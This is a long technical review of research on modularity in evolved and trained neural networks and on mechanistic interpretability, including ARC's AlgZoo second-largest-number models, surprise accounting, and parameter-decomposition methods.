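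The populations contained 600 networks and evolved on separate "islands". Every 10 generations, copies of the 50 best networks on each island moved to the others. Clune (2010) summarises the results in *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks with Generative Encodings Inspired by Developmental Biology*. The networks took a median of 21,000 generations to reach 95% accuracy when the goal was fixed at AND, and 2,800 when the goals switched. Networks evolved with switching goals were also more modular and could adapt from one goal to the other in about three generations, often through a single mutation.

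Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeatedly switching between two goals guides a population towards networks that are close to good solutions for both, and that these networks tend to be modular. They measured modularity with a version of Q rescaled against randomly wired networks, so their scores aren't comparable with the raw Q scores below.

In the retina task, an object appears on both sides in 64 of the 256 patterns and on at least one side in 192, so the AND and OR goals disagree on 128 patterns. Switching between them puts a lot of pressure on a population, because a network that was perfect under the old goal scores only 50% just after a switch. A network that ignores its inputs can score 75% by always answering "no" under AND or always answering "yes" under OR, and changing one bias turns either of these networks into the other. Switching could therefore favour modular networks, but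 it could also trap a search at 75%.

A network can pass with 95% accuracy and still be wrong on 12 of the 256 patterns, so an analyst who finds a clean rule in one of these networks should expect exceptions.

With a fixed goal, evolution is unlikely to produce modules. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, non-modular solutions are far more numerous and usually score better. Even a population that starts out modular soon loses its modules, because many possible mutations add connections between them and one of these almost always improves the score. The review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) reports that modularity also declines once goals stop varying, and that random changes of goal don't produce it. On this account, modularity requires goals that change while their subtasks stay the same.

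### Charging for connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the retina goal fixed and added a connection cost. Their networks had three hidden layers of up to 8, 4 and 2 neurons, with connections only between neighbouring layers. Weights could be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and biases any whole number from −2 to 2. Mutations could add or remove connections. The activation function was tanh(20z), which is almost a threshold.

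Reading such a network requires allowing for three states per neuron in the first hidden layer. With whole-number inputs and weights, each neuron's pre-activation is a whole number, so the neuron outputs 0 if the pre-activation is zero and almost exactly −1 or 1 otherwise. Weights this small also rule out a full positional code for the four pixels on one side.

The cost of a network was the sum of the squared lengths of its connections, with the hidden neurons placed to make that sum as small as possible. Clune and colleagues wanted performance to matter more than cost, so the algorithm considered cost in only 25% of comparisons between networks. In those comparisons, one network beat another only if it was at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks per population.

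| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate groups | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Two neurons that answer the left and right subtasks perfectly | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
| Runs needed to obtain 50 perfect AND networks | 320 | 110 |
| Median generations to adapt from AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
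| Median generations to adapt from OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

The penalty didn't reduce accuracy. Clune and colleagues suggest that it helped because a network with fewer connections has fewer parameters to get right. (The median of 100% may be rounded, since fewer than half of the 110 runs in the later adaptation experiment produced a perfect network.)

The adaptation results are especially informative because the networks had never been exposed to the second goal before the test. Their speed therefore can't come from being tuned to the switch, and modular wiring is the obvious candidate explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the connection cost still applied after the switch, but all the networks compared began with perfect scores.

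A connection cost favours modules here because keeping the left and right sides separate leaves fewer possible connections. A network with all its neurons in use has 8 × 8 + 8 × 4 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 106 possible connections, but only 54 if the two sides stay separate until the output neuron. Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of cost and Q. They found perfect networks across much of the range, which helps explain why selection for performance alone doesn't lead to modules. Among the perfect networks with low connection costs, lower cost went with higher Q.

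Several controls support the result. Counting connections instead of measuring their length had a similar effect. Shuffling the positions of the inputs still gave a Q of 0.35, so the modules don't depend on the left pixels being next to one another. The effect required sparse networks to have an advantage. It didn't appear when the second objective was made of random numbers, or when mutations were ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one. That mutation bias didn't even reduce the number of connections.

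The method also worked on a task with nested XORs and on one with five independent XORs, where almost every run produced a separate module for each XOR. But the connection cost also raised Q on a task with no separate left and right subtasks, which was to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. So a high Q in a network trained this way is weak evidence that the task has separate parts, or that the network's modules match them.

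Penalizing connections can also help networks that learn during their lifetimes. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, evolved networks that had to learn which foods were poisonous in summer and which in winter, then remember both as the seasons alternated. With a penalty on the number of connections, the networks were more modular, learned new foods faster and forgot fewer old ones. However, each season had its own input neurons, so the task was already divided in a way that the wiring could follow.

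### Repeating the goal-switching result

Experiments with modularly varying goals have had mixed results. Clune's 2010 dissertation describes trying to evolve modular retina networks with two other algorithms, HyperNEAT and FT-NEAT. HyperNEAT uses a second evolved network to calculate each weight from the positions of the two neurons it connects, while FT-NEAT evolves the weights directly. Clune switched the goal every 20 or 100 generations and ran each condition 20 times with populations of 500.

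Neither algorithm came close to the accuracy that Kashtan and Alon reported, even in extra runs of up to 30,000 generations. Switching goals also produced worse networks than a fixed AND goal, the opposite of the original result. The HyperNEAT networks had 121 possible connections, including biases. A design with separate sides would use at most 69 of these (57%), but the evolved networks used about 95%, with or without goal switching.

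Clune then removed every connection between the two sides before the output layer. Accuracy rose in every condition except the fixed OR goal, where it fell slightly. Modules would therefore have helped HyperNEAT on most versions of the task, but it didn't find them. Simply making HyperNEAT use fewer connections didn't help, even when the total was about the same as in the modular design, so the benefit depended on which connections were removed.

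The later experiments by Clune and colleagues gave more support to Kashtan and Alon. Switching goals did raise Q when the networks had whole-number weights and removable connections. At the most effective switching rate, it worked about as well as a connection cost in a fixed environment, and the two together worked better than either alone. Switching had less effect than the connection cost at slow rates. Ellefsen and colleagues note in a 2015 review that the benefit of switching appears only at certain rates and can disappear with other kinds of network.

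In 2022, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to reproduce the retina experiment and got non-modular networks under both fixed and varying goals. The team tried different mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods, but still didn't get the modular designs of the original. This wasn't an exact replication, because the team used a simpler method of choosing parents than Kashtan and Alon and didn't attempt the logic circuits. But if modularly varying goals were as general a cause of modularity as Kashtan and Alon proposed, a different way of choosing parents shouldn't remove the effect.

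| Retina experiment | Relevant features | Did switching goals produce more modular networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Kashtan and Alon, 2005 | Few allowed weight values | Yes |
| Clune, 2010 | Weights not limited to a few values, different scoring | No |
| Clune and colleagues, 2013 | Four allowed weight values, removable connections | Yes, at some switching rates |
| AI Safety Camp team, 2022 | Simpler selection of parents | No |

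Another model of how modules evolve, in which networks first evolve to produce one target pattern and later have to produce others that share parts with it, has a related weakness. *Why don't the modules dominate* (2018) notes that modular networks emerged but didn't take over the population, whereas in nature a modular structure usually spreads through a whole species.

### What repeated switching selects for

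The AI Safety Camp team suggested that switching between the same two goals selects for networks tuned to that particular switch. A modular network can adapt to many recombinations of its subtasks, but a non-modular network might adapt to one of them just as quickly. Modular networks have no advantage if that is the only recombination they face during evolution.

The four-input example shows that this is possible. Adding eight weak connections to its modular network brings Q to 0, but the network gives the same answers and still needs only one changed bias to switch from AND to OR. Selection for correct answers and fast switching doesn't directly favor removing the extra connections, but a connection cost does.

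This may also explain why the range of weights matters. The extra connections are harmless because their weights are only 0.2. If the smallest allowed weight were 1, each could change a hidden neuron's output, and evolution would have to remove it or compensate for it. Kashtan and Alon used a small set of weight values, as did Clune and colleagues in 2013, but Clune did not in 2010. This fits the pattern of results, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so the explanation is still a guess.

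The team also considered a simpler explanation, that its search never found the modular solutions. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to test how the evolved networks adapt when the goal changes. Networks tuned to the switch should move between AND and OR within a few generations but have difficulty adapting to a new combination, such as "an object on the left but not on the right". If the search failed to find good designs, the networks should adapt slowly to both. Another test would be to start the population with a hand-built modular network and switch goals as before. If the modules survived, the original search had probably missed them.

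To prevent tuning, the team proposed drawing goals from a large set with shared subtasks and never repeating one. An informal experiment later used a similar approach with gradient descent. The network received two handwritten digits, x and y, and was trained to output either x + y throughout or ax + by, with a and b changing every 10 passes through the data. The experimenter then replaced one digit and measured how much the network's internal activity changed, relative to the size of that activity. If the network had a separate part for each digit, much of the activity should stay the same. The change averaged 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals, over about four successful runs of each. This is a moderate effect in the expected direction, but a network can become less sensitive to a digit without forming modules.

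### Asking for a particular division

An experimenter can reward modules directly instead of waiting for them to emerge. Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen (2019), in *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives*, evolved retina networks with the same layer sizes and weight values as Clune and colleagues. They kept the goal fixed at AND, so their experiments don't test goal switching. In one set of runs, they rewarded only performance. In a second, they also rewarded a high Q, and in a third, they instead added a reward for matching the division an engineer would choose, which separates the left inputs from the right. In a fourth, they rewarded networks for dividing their inputs differently from the rest of the population.

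To measure agreement, the algorithm first finds the division of the network with the highest Q and then looks at which inputs share a group. It averages two scores and subtracts the result from 1. The uniformity score is the share of inputs that are in the most common group for their side. The conflict score is the share of left–right pairs that are in different groups. Three examples show how this works:

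| Groups of inputs in the evolved network | Uniformity | Left–right pairs kept apart | Distance from the intended division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8 of 8 | 16 of 16 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, 6, 7, 8 | 6 of 8 | 10 of 16 | 0.31 |
| All eight together | 8 of 8 | 0 of 16 | 0.5 |

Each condition had 50 runs. Rewarding performance alone typically left all the inputs in one group. Rewarding Q produced the highest Q scores, but only 22% of the final networks had the left–right division, compared with 92% of those rewarded directly for that division. An analyst who wants modules that match known subtasks therefore gets much better results by specifying them than by maximising Q.

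Specifying a division also helped the networks reach perfect scores quickly, as did rewarding a variety of divisions. Rewarding variety led to accurate networks with unexpected groupings, and a reader who assumed that each module handled one side of the retina would misread them.

The benefit depends on the task having the specified parts. For one version of the retina task, Ellefsen and colleagues chose 64 target patterns at random from all 256, so that neither side had a subtask of its own. On this version, rewarding Q or the left–right division led to worse performance than rewarding performance alone, while rewarding variety still helped.

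They also evolved controllers for a six-legged walking robot. They recommended grouping the outputs by the three directions of joint movement, and 42% of the networks rewarded for this division developed it. None of the networks rewarded for high Q did, yet the robot walked about equally well with both kinds of network. When a task can be divided in several workable ways, as this one can, the engineer's choice may have little to do with how a good network operates.

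### When separate wiring means separate functions

All these division scores describe connections. Clune and colleagues also tested outputs, by looking for one neuron that gave the correct answer to the left subtask on every input and another that did so for the right. The left and right inputs were in separate groups in 56% of runs, but only 39% of runs had such a pair of neurons. So in at least 17% of runs, the inputs were in separate groups but no pair of neurons answered both subtasks correctly on every input.

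Béna and Goodman, in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, studied this gap by building networks with a known amount of structural modularity. Each network had two halves of 100 recurrent tanh neurons, and each half received a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. To do this, each half only had to send one bit to the other, indicating whether its digit was odd or even.

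Within each half, every neuron connected to every other. Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that were present. With N neurons in each half, there are 2N² connections inside the halves and 2pN² between them, so a share 1/(1 + p) of all connections is internal. By chance, half of them would be. Therefore

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

This falls from 0.5, when there are no connections between the halves, to 0, when all of them are present.

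They then measured functional specialisation in three ways. Each measure gives a score for a half's own digit and another for the other half's digit, which they combine as

specialisation = (own − other) / (own + other)

For the first measure, they froze the network and retrained only its final readout to name one digit. This was too easy at first, because a readout trained on all 100 neurons could name the digit even when the recurrent weights were random. They then built the networks with a bottleneck of five neurons before the readout, which could carry the identity of a digit but little else about the image. Training a probe on a network's internal activity can mislead in the same way, because the probe may itself compute what the analyst thinks the network computed.

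The second measure used weight masks, which set most of a network's weights to zero and leave the rest at their trained values. Béna and Goodman trained a mask to keep the 5% of weights that were most useful for naming one digit, then counted how many of these were in each half. For the third measure, they held one digit constant, varied the other, and checked how similar each half's activity remained.

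All three measures rose as the connections between the halves became sparser, but only at the extreme did they all show strong specialisation:

| Fraction of connections between halves | Number in each direction | Q | Functional specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | about 1,800 | 0.35 | Little or none |
| 0.11 | 1,100 | 0.40 | Begins to rise substantially by the mask measure |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.49 | Begins to rise by the other two measures |
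| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.50 | High by all three |

A network can have a Q of 0.35, which would usually count as strongly modular, while both halves process both digits. Béna and Goodman conclude that a map of connections isn't enough to show how a network, or a brain, divides its work.

The result doesn't mean that every network with a Q of 0.35 or 0.42 is functionally mixed. The retina networks of Clune and colleagues had far fewer neurons and connections, and some contained neurons that solved the subtasks. Q depends on proportions, whereas how much information can cross a boundary also depends on how many connections cross it and how much each can carry.

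This number also determines how much work a module saves an analyst. Suppose the left side of a retina network consists of threshold units. If it receives no connections from the right side, the analyst has 16 cases to check. Each on-or-off signal from the right can double that count, so four independent signals can raise it to 256, as many as in the whole network. The module still saves work if the signals are few, or if the analyst can show that they don't affect the answer.

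Weight masks can also locate functions without any assumption about which neurons belong together. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber developed this method in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), training a mask for each subtask and comparing which weights the masks kept. Networks often used different weights for different functions, but they failed to reuse weights when a task required the same function in two places. An analyst may therefore find two copies of the same rule in a network.

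The definition of "function" can change the modules too. In *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022), Lange, Rolnick and Kording grouped neurons by how they respond to changes in the input, and separately by how changes in their activity affect the output. Measures of the same type mostly produced similar groups, but the two types agreed little with each other. Neurons that detect similar things may have different effects later in the network, so grouping neurons by their influence on the output is probably better for predicting the effect of an ablation.

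### Training networks to be readable

A connection cost also works with gradient descent, when added to the error being minimised. *Seeing Is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced a method that does this, called brain-inspired modular training. The method gives each neuron a position and penalises each connection according to its weight and length. During training, it also swaps neurons' positions where this shortens the connections. When trained on formulas with independent parts, the networks split into visible modules.

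The evidence of readability was mostly that a person could see the structure in a plot of the network. Such plots help an analyst find modules, but the examples above show why the analyst still has to test what each one does. Soligo and colleagues ran such a test on the grid-navigation networks described earlier. They used penalties that favoured sparse, local connections and found separate modules for movement along different axes. They then changed the weights in these modules before running the network and checked whether the expected movements changed. This tests each module's function but doesn't establish the rule inside it.

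Another approach fixes the groups in advance. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) adds a "clusterability loss", which rewards a network for concentrating its weights within chosen groups of neurons. The measure is

clusterability = sum of squared weights within groups / sum of all squared weights

The resulting networks used smaller and more separate circuits for different outputs. Circuit size is a better measure of readability than clusterability, because it counts the parts that an analyst has to examine for a given behaviour. High clusterability may come with little specialisation. If all the connections in Béna and Goodman's networks had weights of equal size, a clusterability of 85% would correspond to a Q of 0.35, and at that Q they found little or no specialisation.

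Making the weights sparse, without specifying any modules, can also produce small circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each simple task they tested, they removed as much of the model as possible while keeping its performance above a target, and replaced the removed parts with their average activity. They counted the remaining connections to measure how readable the circuit was.

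Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. One of the sparse circuits closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. An early neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

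Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. At a given model size, sparser weights make the model easier to read but less capable. Larger models offer a better trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In the retina task, by contrast, penalizing connections improved both accuracy and modularity, perhaps because a sparse solution happened to suit the task and was easier for evolution to find.

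## What changes when the network has hundreds of parameters

An analyst can list every input for XOR, but not for a network that takes decimal numbers. If the network also reuses its neurons at every step of a sequence, there are soon too many combinations of active neurons to check one by one. This is already a problem in the small AlgZoo models, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into a model with 432 parameters but failed to understand it fully.

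### Finding the second-largest number

The models that ARC has studied for the longest time take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. For 0.5, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the correct output is the first position. The test sequences are random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0.

Each model is a recurrent network of ReLU neurons without biases. It reads one number at a time and updates its hidden neurons by the rule

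new h = ReLU(A·h + B·x)

where h is the list of hidden outputs, x is the next number, A holds the feedback weights between the neurons and B holds one input weight per neuron. All the hidden outputs start at 0. After the last number, a set of output weights turns h into one score for each position, and the highest score wins. A network with d hidden neurons and a sequence of n numbers has d² + d + nd parameters.

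| Hidden neurons | Numbers in sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 hidden neurons |

### Ten parameters

With only two numbers, a and b, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC first rescaled the neurons so that their input weights became 1 and −1. In the hand-built version, all the other weights are also 1 or −1. After the first number, the hidden neurons hold ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a), whose difference is a. The feedback weights combine a with the second number, so the neurons then hold ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b). The difference network for XOR has the same two hidden neurons. The first position's score is b − a and the second's is a − b, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

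The trained weights are less tidy. Suppose that a is positive. The first neuron's final pre-activation is then b − pa and the second's is qa − b, where p is at most 1 and q is at least 1. This leaves three cases:

| Second number | Active neurons | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| b is below pa | second only | always right, since b is smaller than a |
| b is between pa and qa | both | depends on the exact weights |
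| b is above qa | first only | always right, since b is larger than a |

When the first number is negative, there are three more cases of the same kind. The six cases are the network's linear regions, and within each one the output scores are weighted sums of a and b.

The network can make mistakes only where both neurons are active. In that region, it switches from one answer to the other at b = wa, where w is an average of p and q weighted by the output weights. The switch should happen at b = a, so w should be exactly 1. ARC found that w was within about 1 part in 2,048 of this value. On a plot of a against b, the mistakes fall in two thin wedges between the line the network uses and the correct one. Every direction on this plot is equally likely for bell-curve inputs, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle, which is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. This is very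 close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

### Two standards for an explanation

The wedge calculation is an explanation in ARC's sense because it estimates the model's performance from its weights, not from test runs. A crude estimate also qualifies, such as 10% accuracy for a model when all the analyst knows is that it chooses between ten positions. ARC therefore uses two methods to tell good explanations from bad ones.

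Surprise accounting measures how much luck an explanation leaves unexplained. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a correct guess about a coin toss carries one bit. The rule is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the facts the analyst had to check that could have turned out otherwise. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies the rule to a circuit of logic gates. The circuit's eight binary inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate joins the halves. The circuit looks random but outputs "true" for all 256 input patterns.

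| What the analyst has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR, which is true 3/4 of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in the top half also faces an OR in the bottom half, and vice versa | 23 | 0 | 23 |

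Together, the last three observations show that the bottom half is the exact opposite of the top half. One half is always true, so the OR gate is always true. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates barely lowers the total at first, but the final explanation depends on that pattern.

ARC says an analyst fully understands a model when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. For the 10-parameter model, ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs of the parameters and the sizes of the feedback weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in the regions with one active neuron, and 11 for each of the two near-perfect matches. The 4 bits seem unnecessary, because those comparisons follow from the earlier ones. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible figure for the optimisation too, because training probably had to produce the near-perfect matches,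 but it did not measure this.

Checking every region works here because there are only six. In the 432-parameter model, each of 16 neurons is on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. Even if most of them never occur, a list of regions would contain far more surprise than the weights could hold. At 32 bits per parameter, the weights take up 13,824 bits, and the optimisation can't have supplied more than that. By this standard, an exhaustive list of cases stops working as an explanation once a tiny network gets slightly larger.

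Under ARC's other standard, a good explanation should give an estimate at least as accurate as random sampling would with the same amount of computing. One run of the 432-parameter model takes about 2,900 multiplications, so running it on 10,000 random sequences would take about 29 million and give an estimate of its accuracy that was typically off by 0.2 percentage points. For the 10-parameter model, a handful of operations gave an estimate that random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of samples to match.

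An estimate for one model could be close by luck, and a supposed explanation could just contain the right answer. ARC avoids both problems by adding enough noise to the model's weights to noticeably change its accuracy, then averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. ARC thinks matching sampling's accuracy is easier than fully understanding the model, but would still call it a major breakthrough for the 432-parameter model.

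### Five neurons out of sixteen

For the 32-parameter model, ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately. Their estimates roughly matched the results of sampling. They think they more or less fully understand the model, although they are less sure of this than they are for the ten-parameter model.

The 432-parameter model needed a different approach, so they looked for groups of neurons with a recognisable job. After rescaling, they found five neurons, numbered 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, that receive almost nothing from the other eleven. With the small weights left out and the others rounded, their update rules are

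new N2 = ReLU(N2 + N4)
new N4 = ReLU(x − N2 − N4)
new N6 = ReLU(N2 − x)
new N7 = ReLU(N2 + N4 − x)
new N1 = ReLU(N2 + N4 + N6 − N7 − x)

Running these rules on the four-number example makes them easier to follow:

| Latest number | N2 | N4 | N6 | N7 | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

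N2 holds the largest number up to the previous step, and N4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the running maximum, or 0 if every number so far is negative. N7 is the running maximum minus the latest number.

N6 computes the same quantity as N7 but leaves out the number just before the latest one, and N1 leaves out the number before that. In the last row, N1 leaves out 1.2, so the largest remaining number is 0.5, and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Since 1.2 is the largest number in the sequence, the maximum without it is the second-largest, which is what the task requires. ARC calls these leave-one-out maxima. Its hand-built network with 22 neurons computes all ten and reaches 99% accuracy.

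ARC gives three reasons why this analysis is incomplete, even though the rules are clear and the hand-built network works better than the trained one. Most of the other eleven neurons have dense connections, which makes them much harder to isolate. ARC also couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network, so it had shown one way to do the task but not how the trained network does it. Finally, the rules are approximate, and the errors matter more for neurons that depend on several others. The analysis therefore gave no adequate estimate of the model's accuracy.

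### What readers of AlgZoo found

ARC invited others to try, and the comments on the post contain two substantial partial readings. One commenter on ARC's post modelled the feedback into neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 as

feedback ≈ a(δ) × M + b(δ) × max(S, 0)

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is the number of steps since M appeared. Each neuron has its own coefficients a and b, which change with δ. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation overall, though nearer 95% on some subsets. This is roughly what leave-one-out neurons should produce, since their value depends on S only when the number they ignore is M. The commenter had traced only part of the way from the weights to this behaviour. They also hadn't studied most of the other neurons or found how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

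Martin Keane, who worked on the whole network, found that setting every input except the two largest to zero raised accuracy to 100%, so the network's mistakes seem to come from interference by the smaller numbers. Almost every ablation hurt accuracy badly, so there were no unused neurons to remove. The order of the two largest numbers also mattered. When the largest came first, each possible gap between the two produced a different pattern of inactive neurons.

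Another comment in the same thread describes how the network might output a position. The hidden state moves along a spiral from step to step, and the output weights convert its angle on the spiral into a score for each position. A correction about a quarter of the size indicates which of the two numbers came first. The word-repeating network that Momeni and colleagues studied also encoded position partly as a rotation.

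Another commenter asked whether this account could be turned into an estimate of accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in test runs. Keane responded by recording which neurons were active at each step. A ReLU network is linear once that pattern is fixed, so one can multiply the weight matrices for all the steps into a single matrix. When the largest number came first, three directions in that matrix accounted for 94–98% of the variation in the output scores. When it came second, one direction accounted for 87–93%. This makes the problem much smaller, but the patterns of active neurons still came from running the network. ARC's challenge appears to have no published solution as of December 2026.

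### Estimating outputs without test runs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already observed. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an extreme example. Suppose a network has n binary inputs, a rough calculation from its weights predicts an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 for all of the hundred input combinations someone tries. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would estimate 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred observed 1s and keeps the predicted average of 0 for all other combinations. If the network always outputs 1, the mechanistic estimate will be right only once it accounts for why.

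A mechanistic estimate is easy for a single ReLU neuron. If its inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and its weights are 3 and 4, its pre-activation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron's average output is that standard deviation divided by √(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating the average from ten thousand samples instead would leave an error of about 0.03. Later layers are harder because their inputs are the outputs of ReLU neurons, which are neither normally distributed nor independent of one another.

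*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) handles later layers by tracking cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with averages and covariances and continues with measures of how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons, it outperformed sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

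These networks had random weights, though, so they had no learned strategy to explain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to start from random networks and then adjust its estimates as training adds structure, but it has mostly not done the second step yet. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, from mid-2026, calls good estimates for trained networks "challenging, even for tiny models", and adds that the methods for random networks break down as depth grows. The contest offered $100,000 in prizes for better methods on random networks only, though AIcrowd, its co-organiser, describes trained networks as the ultimate goal. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of ARC's researchers writes that the organisation doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of learned structure, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

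Formal proof is a stricter alternative. Jason Gross and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. The longest proof checked every input and gave an exact figure, while shorter proofs relied on understanding the network and gave looser bounds. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center argue that proofs won't work for large networks, because a proof must bound the worst case for every interaction between parts, including accidental ones. Their own estimates assume that parts are unrelated unless someone has identified a connection. For Gross and colleagues' network, such an estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the shorter proofs did, but these estimates can be wrong when there is a connection nobody has noticed.

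### Automating the reading

ARC's researchers found the five neurons by inspecting the weights, but this would take too long for much larger networks. Several groups have tried to automate the work, using methods designed to find different things.

MIPS, a method from 2024, turns recurrent networks into Python programs. It trains a small network on a task, then simplifies the hidden state without changing what the network computes, much like the standard forms described earlier. If the simplified state takes only whole-number or binary values, MIPS can tabulate the next state for each state and input, then search for a formula that fits the table. It produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs for the same tasks directly, solved 30, but it failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The method suits strategies built on counts, carries and other discrete steps. It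 would probably work poorly on the running-maximum neurons, which can hold any positive number.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) read networks from the signs of their weights, an approach they call combinatorial interpretability. They studied small networks trained by gradient descent to compute logical expressions. In their account, inputs that belong to the same expression have positive weights into a shared set of hidden neurons, which serves as a code for that expression. Suppose x and y both feed neurons 1, 2 and 5, while y and z both feed neurons 2, 3 and 6. Neuron 2 responds to both pairs, so its role is hard to identify in isolation, but each pair still has its own set. Adler and colleagues recovered complete accounts of several networks this way, without running them on any inputs.

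The signs of the weights don't show what a network encodes in their magnitudes. In the symmetry detector that Rumelhart and colleagues trained, for example, the signs show that mirrored inputs oppose each other but not that the weights are in a 1:2:4 ratio.

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into simpler parts, chosen so that only a few matter for any one input. The simplest part of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, which computes one weighted sum of its inputs and outputs multiples of that sum. The feedback between N2 and N4 in the AlgZoo model is an example. It computes N2 + N4, the running maximum, then adds it to one neuron's pre-activation and subtracts it from the other's. A method that finds this part identifies the running maximum directly, although no single neuron holds it.

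Attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025) splits a network's weights into parts. For a given input, it estimates how much each part contributes to the output and keeps only the top few. It trains the parts so that those few reproduce the network's output and all the parts together add up to the original weights. The method recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, but it required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings.

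Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (also 2025), uses rank-one parts. It trains a predictor of which parts matter for each input, then scales down the others by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. This is a stricter test than removing all the supposedly unimportant parts at once, because errors that cancel in one combination are unlikely to cancel in all of them. The method was more robust than the earlier one and handled somewhat larger toy networks.

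By late 2026, researchers had applied the approach to a small language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert words to and from numbers. The method could use up to 38,912 rank-one parts across the model's 24 weight matrices, but used about 10,000. On average, 205 were active at each position in a text, or 2.1% of those in use.

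This is a large reduction, but a list of parts doesn't explain the network's strategy. An analyst still has to work out what each of the 205 parts reads and writes and how they combine, and a different set is active at the next position. Researchers could check the toy networks' results against known mechanisms, but nobody knows the right decomposition of a language model. Different sets of parts might describe it equally well, as happened with Méloux and colleagues' XOR circuits.

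### What carries over to large models

Some ideas that explain small networks also appear in language models. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how Qwen, an open language model, finds the largest number in a list. At each number, the model computes a yes-or-no flag for whether that number is the largest so far. It does this by combining local comparisons made by individual neurons.

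The AlgZoo network makes a similar comparison, since N4 responds only to a new maximum. But its neurons must carry the maximum forward, because a recurrent network can't look back at earlier inputs. Qwen is a transformer, so it can look back, and at this stage it doesn't store the position of the maximum when the current number isn't the largest. The study doesn't establish how a later component turns the flags into a final position. An analyst who has read the small network would know to look for a running comparison in Qwen, but would be wrong to expect Qwen to implement it the same way.

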